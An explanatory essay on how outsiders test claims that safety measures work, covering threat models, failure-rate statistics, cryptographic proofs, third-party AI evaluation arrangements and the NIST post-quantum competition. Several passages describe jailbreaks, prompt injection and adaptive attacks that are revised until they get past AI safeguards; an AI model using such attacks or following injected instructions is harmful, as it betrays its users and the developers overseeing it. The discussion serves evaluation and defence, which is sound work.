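# How outside scrutiny tests claims that a technical safety measure works

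## What a safety claim says and who checks it

A safety claim is a statement that a specific measure prevents a specific harm, under stated conditions and against a stated opponent. The maker of a cipher claims that nobody without the key can read a message. An election authority claims that nobody can alter votes inside its machines without being noticed, and an AI company claims that its safeguards stop a chatbot from helping to build a weapon. In outside scrutiny, people who did not build the measure try to find out whether such a claim holds. They may be paid inspectors, entrants in a public competition, or strangers who bought the product in a shop.

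### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot filter "blocks 99% of attacks". The figure is precise, but a buyer cannot tell from it what the company measured.

The claim leaves unclear exactly which measure was tested. The chatbot behind the filter probably refuses many dangerous requests anyway, so the 99% may describe the filter and chatbot together. The buyer also does not know which version the company tested. This is a practical problem with AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors the access they would need to reassess them.

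The harm is unclear too. The company could count an attack as blocked when the filter flags a message, or only when the user ends up with no usable help, and the two counts would differ. Designers also sometimes protect the wrong thing. *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, describes a prepaid electricity meter that ran on tokens from a shop. Its designers protected the amount of credit on the token but not the tariff, which led to tokens that kept a meter running almost for ever.

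The conditions of a safety claim include the language, the length of the conversation and the rate of false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because a filter that rejects every message blocks 100% of attacks but makes the chatbot unusable.

The last part of a safety claim is the opponent, which security engineers describe in a threat model: what the opponent wants, knows, can reach and can spend. Say the company collected 1,000 attack messages from the internet, ran each one once and saw ten get through. Its attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal, is 1%. That figure may fairly describe the risk from an opponent who copies one message and gives up, but it badly understates the risk from one who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100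 attempts, and about 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent, since some people would fail 300 times in the same way, while others would learn from each refusal and succeed on the tenth. Anyone who succeeds can also pass the message on.

An outsider could check a more specific claim. For example, a company might claim that version 2.1 of its filter, at default settings in front of a named chatbot, stops a member of the public who sends up to 500 messages from obtaining working instructions for a listed set of crimes, and turns away no more than one harmless request in 200. A break is a demonstration that a measure fails to do what its maker claimed within its own threat model. An outsider who gets the instructions within the stated limits has broken the filter. Someone who first steals the company's source code has not, because the claim doesn't cover that attack, though customters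 might reasonably want a claim that does.

### Accidents and opponents

Engineers mostly test whether a product works, but the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) pointed out in *Security in the Real World* that such tests reveal nothing about whether it is secure. Someone who encrypts and decrypts a file learns only that the encryption program functions. A thousand ordinary users could try the program for a month and learn little more, because none of them is trying to defeat it.

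Anderson and Needham illustrate the difference with two computers. Murphy's computer fails by chance, while Satan's computer is controlled by an opponent and gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. A fault triggered by one input in a billion hardly matters on Murphy's computer, but on Satan's the opponent searches for that input and, once it is found, sends it every time. Average quality matters little against such an opponent. Schneier describes art thieves in California who cut through the walls of houses with a chainsaw, bypassing whatever locks the owners had fitted.

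In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and search for failures. A static test set is a fixed list of known attacks, which testers run unchanged against every defence. In an adaptive attack, somebody who knows the particular defence designs an attack for it and revises it until it succeeds or the budget runs out. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) distinguishes static from adaptive attacks by feedback, describing static attacks as templates that take no account of the defence and adaptive attackers as using the result of each attempt to rewrite the next. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of testing AI safeguards on lists of attacks that worked against earlier models. A developer can block every attack on such a list without making new attacks any harder.

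Two kinds of attack on AI systems recur in this literature. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its developers built it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the AI system reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. Nasr and colleagues explain that a jailbreak sets the user against the developer, while prompt injection sets a third party against the user. A safeguard against one may not help against the other.

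Testers also differ in what they can see. A tester with white-box access can examine a system's code, its design or, for an AI model, its weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Nasr and colleagues further distinguish black-box services that return a score for each possible next word from those that return only the finished text. Schneier never did black-box testing in his own business. He argued that a black-box tester spends much of the client's money working out how the product functions, when the client could hand over the source code and design documents.

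### Why designers are poor judges of their own work

Schneier had often remarked that anyone can devise a security system that they cannot break themselves, and in 2004 the writer Cory Doctorow named this "Schneier's law". *Schneier's Law* traces the idea to the mathematician Charles Babbage, who observed in 1864 that everyone who knows even a little about deciphering believes he can construct a cipher that nobody else can solve.

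A designer's failure to break their own design doesn't show whether the design is good. Designers normally repair any weakness they spot before release, so almost every design that reaches the public, good or bad, has a designer who cannot break it. Yet designers still offer this as proof. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, once did the same. A reader commenting under Schneier's post quotes Zimmermann's recollection of a scheme from his college days that he thought would defeat any intelligence agency. Years later he found it in textbooks as a simple homework exercise in code-breaking.

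Schneier links this to psychology experiments in which people who scored at the 12th percentile on tests of humour, grammar and logic placed themselves at the 62nd. That cannot be the whole explanation, since none of the tests concerned security and Schneier's law applies to the best cryptographers as well as the worst. It seems more likely that designers search for flaws using the same assumptions they made when designing. For example, Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that let two computers prove their identities to each other, and nobody noticed a flaw in it for seventeen years.

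Commercial interest has the same effect. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop on AI evaluation that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

A quick review by somebody else is only a modest improvement. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier imagines a builder whose earlier bridges fell down and whose fourth has stood for a month, through two rainstorms. Few people would drive a lorry over it. Schneier writes that a competent analyst can break most amateur ciphers after a short review, and that in most cases nobody looks at the rest again.

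### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secrecy

A designer who needs outsiders to check a system must decide how much to show them. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, gave the classic answer in an 1883 article on military ciphers. The second of his six requirements, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains that security then rests on the choice of key alone. An army can change a key in minutes, but if it depends on a secret machine, it must replace every machine once the enemy captures one.

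The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), made the same assumption, "that the enemy knows the system being used", and gave two reasons for it. First, it makes little difference to the theory. An analyst who does not know which of three ciphers produced a message can treat the choice as part of the key. If the ciphers have equally many keys, this triples the number of possibilities, while adding two binary digits to the key would quadruple it. Second, Shannon called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, since a designer must expect the enemy to eventually discover the system. Nasr and colleagues apply this assumption to AI safeguards and add that the attacker should have ample computing power.

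Under Kerckhoffs's principle, Petitcolas notes, designers need only treat the method as public while they create it. Neither Kerckhoffs nor Shannon concluded that they must publish it. Governments often keep the ciphers for classified material secret as an additional layer of protection, even where those ciphers might well remain secure if exposed.

Secrecy has real value as a layer of protection. Shannon's "long run" leaves room for secrecy to work in the short run, and an order for tomorrow's attack needs protection for only a day. A criminal without access to a product's design must spend the same hours reconstructing it as a black-box tester does. Disclosure can also give a working attack to people who could never have found it themselves, before the owners of the faulty product have had time to replace it. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, similarly says in *An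 update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could be useful to malicious actors. The company adds that some of it is commercially sensitive, which is a weaker reason from the public's point of view.

The traditional reply is that serious attackers already know about the flaws. When the locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs showed the public in 1851 how to pick the best locks of the day, he told his critics that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". Secrecy also keeps out friendly reviewers, so flaws last longer, and it lets a maker hide that its product is bad. In any particular case, the answer depends on whether attackers would find the flaw unaided and how fast the maker can repair it. A company can change a chatbot filter overnight, but replacing a cipher built into millions of radios takes much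 longer. Many researchers compromise by telling the maker first and publishing after a fixed period.

Another compromise is to show everything to a few reviewers in private. The maker keeps its secrets, but the public has to rely on the reviewers and on the terms under which they work.

### Who does the testing

Apart from the designer, testers may be people the designer pays, an official body, members of the public who accept an invitation, or outsiders whom nobody asked. The usual form of standing invitation is a bug bounty, an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under set rules. The typical terms are these:

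| Tester | What they can see | Who chooses the scope | Who may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The designer | Everything | The designer | The designer, who may also keep quiet |
| A tester the designer pays | Whatever the contract allows, up to full code and design | The designer, or both by negotiation | The designer; the tester only as far as the contract allows |
| An official body | Whatever the law or an agreement with the maker provides | The body, within its mandate and its access | The body, often without confidential details |
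| An invited public | Usually the finished product; in open competitions, the full design | The organiser, through the rules | The organiser, and participants as far as the rules allow |
| An uninvited outsider | Whatever anyone can buy, download or take apart | The outsider | The outsider, at some legal risk |

Testers often fit more than one of these rows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts access to models and free use of them from the companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In early 2025 it also tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, shared non-public information about how they used and monitored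 AI, and then approved which parts of that information METR could disclose.

AI companies and outside assessors bargained hard over publication rights in the autumn of 2026. In October Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the pilot and its protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. One of the four, Transluce, agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another, Apollo Research, negotiated four months for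 a team of six, with limits on what the team may see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of the work. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell whether assessors who report no problems were able to search widely enough to find them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

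What a tester can see also depends on timing. Outsiders have often received an AI model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst failures may happen while a company is still using the model internally, and because much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone can't reveal.

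Official status does not guarantee control over testing either. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI testing institutes (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who did what in the network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's staff built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili for the 2025 test of AI agents, but the researchers found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three tests.

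Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation and can report without undue influence from the developer or their equipment suppliers. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests and continue evaluating over time. By this standard, an unpaid tester can still be dependent if it might lose next year's access over a harsh report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this position to the conflicts of interest in financial auditing. Outsiders who test without an invitation avoid most of this pressure but usually have the least access, and Adan and colleagues note that people who probe AI models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

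### What would show that one practice is better

Anyone comparing these arrangements first needs a base rate, the share of all measures of a given kind that failed. A collection of famous breaks can't supply it, because it leaves out the measures that held. Researchers can calculate the known-failure rate, which is the share of a group that somebody has publicly broken so far. This rate is a lower bound on the share that can be broken, because many of the measures have had little serious testing.

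The next requirement is a comparison group. Imagine that outsiders have broken 30 of 100 openly reviewed ciphers and 5 of 100 secret ones. The secret ciphers may be better, or fewer people may have tried to break them. Review reveals failures, and it prevents later ones when designers fix what reviewers find. A useful count therefore separates the breaks that reviewers found before a measure went into use from those that came afterwards. The groups may also have differed from the start, since teams that invite experts to attack their work may be more careful. Randomly assigning measures to different kinds of review would address this problem. Where that is impossible, researchers have to match measures by purpose, value to attackers and the effort people have spent trying to break them.

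Outside scrutiny can also take years to find a flaw. Anderson and Needham report that a flaw in Needham's protocol took seventeen years to surface, and that one in a 1982 protocol by Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco took twelve. A study that stopped after ten years would have missed both.

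## What testing and proof can establish in theory

Tests can put an upper limit on how often a measure fails, but only against attacks like the ones the testers tried. A proof can cover every attack of a defined kind if its assumptions hold and the real product matches the mathematical description.

### The rule of three

If a tester attacks a chatbot filter 300 times and never gets through, the filter's failure rate could still be above zero. A filter that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass the same test about 74% of the time. But the tester can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

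Call the filter's chance of failing on any one attempt p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it holds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result becomes less likely as p rises, and the usual convention is to stop at the value of p that would produce one only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If one succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%. In a test of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, no attack succeeded in 720 attempts, which gives a bound of about 0.4%.

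The number n counts independent attempts, and AI testers may have fewer of these than they think. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 scenarios, each run ten times. If the filter always reacts the same way to a given scenario, the repeats add no information and n is 30. If chance affects each run, n lies between 30 and 300. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates n by dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how closely runs of the same scenario agree, from 0 (no more closely than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (exactly).

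| Agreement between repeats (ρ) | Effective n | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

A tester can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every run had the same result. The tester has to use an estimate from other tests or report the cautious figure.

Even results from 300 truly independent scenarios apply only to the kind of attack those scenarios represent. If all 300 were in English, the failure rate for attacks in Welsh could be anything from 0 to 100%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stressed that test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Engineers can at least record how pilots use a flight computer. But an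 opponent like the one controlling Anderson and Needham's "Satan's computer" chooses inputs after the test and looks for ones that make the safety measure fail.

Testers can partly address this problem by counting attackers instead of attacks. If ten separate teams each spend a month attacking a filter and all fail, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of such teams that would succeed. This bound is much weaker than 1%, but it applies to attackers who adapt. It still depends on the ten teams resembling the real opponents in skill and resources.

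### Very low failure rates

An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is reasonable, since a critical system that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, however, testers would need to run a system for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show that it meets the requirement.

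In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so somebody testing one such computer would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. Budgets rarely allowed for testing more than ten computers at once. With ten, the average wait would be 114,000 years, and even with 10,000 it would be 114 years.

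Extrapolating from a program's improvement as engineers repair its faults can still require impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed the first six bugs from one program, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the program would reach the flight computer's target once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

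Developers may also hope to make a system safer by combining several imperfect safeguards. Suppose three teams separately write the same program, the computer follows the majority, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. An AI company makes the same assumption of independence when it multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards together, and it also faces attackers who look for messages that get past all of them.

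Littlewood and Strigini also asked what somebody should expect from a system after watching it run without a failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system and sees it run for a time t₀, the probability that it will survive a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer starts with no opinion either way about a system, 1,000 hours without a failure give only an even chance of another 1,000. The observer can be 95% confident of just the next 53 hours. An observer could start with a more favourable opinion, but then most of the final confidence comes from that opinion. For example, somebody who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only 1,000, must essentially believe, before the test begins, that the system will achieve this. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded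 in n projects out of n, the chance that it will succeed in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave an 8% chance that the next project will fall short.

Low failure rates are easier to demonstrate when a test takes much less time than the use it represents. At a tenth of a second per message, a computer could send an AI filter three million messages in three and a half days, enough to support an upper bound of one in a million on its failure rate. But someone must also judge whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often makes a test slower than real operation. If the messages were machine-written, far fewer than three million would probably be independent.

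### Anderson's bug arithmetic

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), applied similar reasoning to a contest between an attacker and a defender. He imagined a large product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Testing would therefore find one bug every 1,000 hours on average.

An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year finds about 10,000, or 1% of the million bugs, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug after one year is also about 1%. (Anderson's article gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which do not follow from its own figures. The corrected numbers strengthen the argument.) After ten years the attacker has found about ten bugs, and the defender has probably found one of them, despite doing 10,000 times as much work.

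Anderson considered several things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs 100 helpers, or somebody to trade with, but still costs far less to fund than the defender. A single repair, such as a new compiler, may remove a whole class of bugs at once. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the product small enough for testers to find all the bugs in it, although Anderson doubted that software companies would accept the inconvenience to developers.

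The calculation also assumes that the bugs are equally well hidden, and the result would be very different if they were not. Suppose that 1,000 of the bugs take a million hours each to surface, on average, and that the rest practically never do. The attacker still finds about one bug in 1,000 hours. But in ten million hours, the defender has a more than 99.99% chance of finding each of those 1,000 bugs, and so almost certainly knows about the attacker's bug already.

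Real bugs vary widely in how often they cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In products like these, heavy testing by the defender removes the bugs an attacker would be most likely to find first. Anderson's conclusion probably holds best where the attacker searches differently from the defender, since a bug that one method would almost never find can be easy to find with another.

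A defender may not need to find every bug. *The worst truism in information security*, an essay from the software engineer Alex Gaynor's website, argues that defenders win when breaking into a system costs more than it yields. Isolating parts of a program from one another, for example, can force an attacker to find several bugs and chain them together. Raising the cost of an attack works better against thieves than against a government or anyone else whose aim isn't profit.

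### What a security proof covers

Most proofs in cryptography are security reductions, which Koblitz and Menezes (2019) divide into four parts in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. The first describes the scheme exactly. The second defines the attacker by specifying what counts as success, what the attacker can see and how much computing they can do. The third states an assumption, for instance that nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a very large number. The fourth proves that if any attacker succeeded, the assumption would be false.

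The proof starts by assuming that some program can break the scheme. It then supplies a second program, which disguises a factoring problem as an instance of the scheme, runs the first program on it and works out the factors from the result. Anyone who could break the scheme could therefore factor large numbers, so the scheme can't be broken if nobody can factor such numbers.

A security proof that converts any program that breaks a system into one that factors large numbers gives a weaker guarantee if the conversion is inefficient. Suppose the factoring program has to run the attack program about a billion times (2³⁰) to factor one number, and that factoring it takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2⁹⁸ steps. Koblitz and Menezes warn that such a gap can make a correct proof meaningless for the key sizes people use. The assumption that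 the underlying problem is hard may also turn out to be false, as it did for some candidates in the competition for encryption that resists quantum computers.

Sometimes a proof covers a slightly different version of a product from the one people use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each displays a six-digit number and the owner checks that they match. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. According to Koblitz and Menezes, Lindell's proof dealt with a version in which the six digits depended on everything the devices had exchanged, but in real devices the digits depended on only part of it.

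### The failure of OCB2

A block cipher encrypts a short block of fixed length, and a mode of operation applies it to longer messages. Phillip Rogaway published the mode OCB2 in 2004 with a proof that it kept messages secret and exposed any tampering. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009. In autumn 2018 three groups of researchers broke it. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combines their reports. An attacker could forge messages and, by interfering with the traffic, read encrypted ones in full.

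OCB2's block cipher was sound, but the mode relied on an internal component that was secure only under certain restrictions, which OCB2 did not always meet. Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu noticed this while rereading the proof for educational purposes. They believed the design was secure and tried several times to repair what looked like a tiny flaw, but found ways to forge messages instead. Within three weeks of their announcement, other researchers had extended the attack to recover whole messages. ISO removed OCB2 from the standard in 2019.

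The attacks did not affect OCB3, the successor that Rogaway had recommended for years. But Liénardy and Lafitte (2023), in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces*, found that its proof also contained a condition that the specification did not enforce. A nonce is a number that a sender uses only once with a given key. The proof did not cover nonces shorter than six bits, and with such nonces an attacker could again defeat both secrecy and tamper detection. The practical risk was much smaller than with OCB2 because the designers had advised users to choose a fixed nonce length, such as 12 bytes. Adding one line to the specification fixes the problem.

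### Bugs in formally verified software

In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program's code meets a written specification. This should prevent mistakes that a tired human reader would overlook. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which run on several servers and keep their data consistent. The researchers read the code and specifications, fed the systems faulty network traffic and files, and checked whether they had bugs known from other systems.

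They found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Typical consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code linking the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Servers crash or return wrong results |
| Verification tools | 3 | The checker may accept an incorrect program |
| Specification and its tests | 2 | The proof does not guarantee what users expect |

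Chapar's proof, for example, was correct under its assumption of a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for errors in the protocols. They found none, which is good evidence that verification works, since mature unverified systems of this type have many such errors. But they studied only three research prototypes and might have missed bugs in parts they examined less closely, such as the operating system. The results also suggest that an outside reviewer should begin with the kinds of components that contained the bugs. These typically came to only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of what the proofs assumed to be correct, and a test kit aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

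### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers have argued for two decades about how much a security proof is worth. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Koblitz and Menezes argued that theorem-and-proof mathematics had limited relevance to the security of public-key systems and often produced misleading papers. The Journal of Cryptology eventually published the article as a position paper, and its *Editor's Note* (2007) acknowledged that some researchers thought it unsuitable.

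In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich called these claims "utterly wrong" and accused the pair of basic philosophical mistakes. In a blog post, *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, the computer scientist Luca Trevisan responded to a later article by Koblitz. He found it hard to see how a statement could be more likely to be true without a proof than with one, or how intuition could protect against more attacks than a method that defines a class of attacks and rules them out.

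Koblitz and Menezes, who do not want to abolish proofs, wrote in 2019 that proofs make designers more precise and let testers concentrate on the attacks that remain. They object partly to the word "proof", because people outside the field take it to mean certainty. They would prefer "argument", because it encourages people to ask questions. They also, in effect, reply to Trevisan's point by showing that pursuing a proof can make a design worse. Some cryptographers redesigned protocols so that their proofs no longer needed an idealised assumption about one component. In one family of protocols, those redesigned versions are essentially the only ones known to be directly vulnerable to a type of attack that causes hardware faults.

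The more serious disagreement is about how far to trust a proof that few people have checked. Koblitz and Menezes list ten prominent proofs with errors that were corrected two to eleven years later. They blame rushed conference deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. Their list doesn't show how often proofs are wrong, because it leaves out those that held up. An error in a proof also doesn't always mean that the scheme is insecure, and researchers have repaired several of the proofs that Koblitz and Menezes criticise.

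OCB2 supports the concern about unchecked proofs, because the error in its proof went unnoticed for fourteen years. But it is also a good example for defenders of proofs, because Inoue and Minematsu found the weakness by reading the proof. If the design had been supported only by its author's intuition, they would have had no specific step to check.

### Certified defences

Some AI researchers have tried to prove that their safeguards work, partly because defences supported only by tests so often failed when others re-tested them. Much of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an AI model misread them. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that these are still a problem. They misled several leading commercial models with subtly altered images, using basic techniques more than a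 decade old.

A certified defence mathematically guarantees that no alteration below a stated size will change the model's answer. A well-known example is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a precise guarantee in 2019. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them all and takes the most common label. An attacker who alters the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so only a limited share of the labels can change.

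If the winning label's share of the votes is q and the noise has standard deviation σ, no alteration smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

can change the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so a share of 90% gives 1.28. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5, a 90% share gives a radius of 0.64.

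The defender has to estimate q from a sample, so the rule of three applies again. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, q is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37. The rule is more reliable here than in an ordinary security test because the defender generates the noise and can make every copy independent, while the attacker controls only the image to which the noise is added. The guarantee therefore covers attacks within the radius, including those not yet invented.

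However, the radius is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and a change of size 0.64, spread evenly, would alter each by less than half of one brightness level out of 256. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each value by half its range has a size of 8.7, far outside the guarantee. The defender can enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but the classifier then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can receive a certificate for its wrong answer.

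Even defining a small alteration is harder for chatbots. Somebody can change every word of a dangerous request and still ask for the same thing, while adding "not" can reverse its meaning. A guarantee that covered all messages differing from a known attack by at most three words would leave out most rephrasings of it.

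## Open competitions in cryptography

In an open competition, designers publish complete ciphers, anyone may attack them, and the organiser drops weaker entries over several rounds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen some of its most important encryption standards this way. Because NIST publishes every entry it accepts, researchers can calculate how often such proposals fail.

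### How a competition runs

NIST begins with a call specifying the cipher's purpose and required strength. Each team submits a full specification, several versions of different strengths, and a statement of the security property it claims. Researchers post their attacks in public, and teams repair or abandon their designs. After each round, NIST names the entries it wants studied further. In *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition*, Schneier (2022), who took part in two earlier competitions, likens the process to a demolition derby.

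Entrants have a strong motive to attack rival entries, since each one that is broken improves their own chances. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, for example, had entries in the competition described below and helped to break four entries in its first round. NIST's staff attacked entries too.

The best-known winner is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects most of the world's encrypted data. NIST accepted fifteen entries in 1998, cut them to five in 1999 and published a standard based on the Belgian design Rijndael in 2001. Based on those fifteen entries, the estimated chance of an entry being publicly broken within a year was about one in three. But after 25 years, the best published attack on the full AES cipher is only about four times faster than trying every key.

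AES requires both parties to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography lets strangers set up such a key over the internet and lets software companies sign their updates, but its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. The RSA system, for instance, would fail if somebody could quickly factor very large numbers. A large quantum computer could do that, so in 2016 NIST asked for replacements that would resist quantum attacks.

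Teams sent in 82 designs by the 2017 deadline, and NIST accepted 69 as complete. It advanced 26 to a second round in 2019, named seven finalists and eight alternates in 2020, and picked four winners in 2022. In August 2024 it published the first three standards. Physics World's *NIST publishes first set of finalized post-quantum encryption standards* explains that two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are the entries formerly called Kyber and Dilithium. The third came from the entry SPHINCS+.

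### Half the entries failed

These 69 entries give the best available count of how often experts' confident proposals fail. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many had failed by November 2023.

Bernstein counted an entry as broken if somebody had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128, the version of AES with a 128-bit key. NIST required every entry to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, and estimated that finding an AES-128 key would take about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. Bernstein judged the designs as submitted in 2017, ignoring later repairs and programming errors. If it was unclear how much computation an attack needed, he counted the entry as unbroken.

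| Group | Entries | Broken by November 2023 | Known-failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All accepted entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Entries that survived round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Entries that NIST chose for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |

(NIST's own list for round two has 26 names. Bernstein counted merged entries separately and left out two that had changed substantially since 2017.)

The result does not depend much on borderline cases. In 20 of the 33 breaks, researchers ran the attack, in some cases in less than a minute. The other 13 are based on estimates of how much computation the attack would take, and only one of these estimates, for an entry called EMBLEM, is near the threshold. Schneier gives different totals for the early rounds, with 25 entries attacked badly enough to remove them in round one and eight more in round two, but he doesn't define what he counted.

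Some entries were broken within weeks, and a few probably should never have been submitted. But amateur entries can't explain the failures in the third row of the table, because NIST had examined those designs for a year and chosen them for further study. If each had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, ten or more of the 28 would fail in about one in 4,000 competitions.

Attackers broke 21 of the 69 entries in the first round, which lasted about thirteen months. That share, 30%, was also close to the AES figure. Nearly two decades of extra experience had not made a new design noticeably more likely to survive its first year, though public-key ciphers are harder to design than ciphers like AES.

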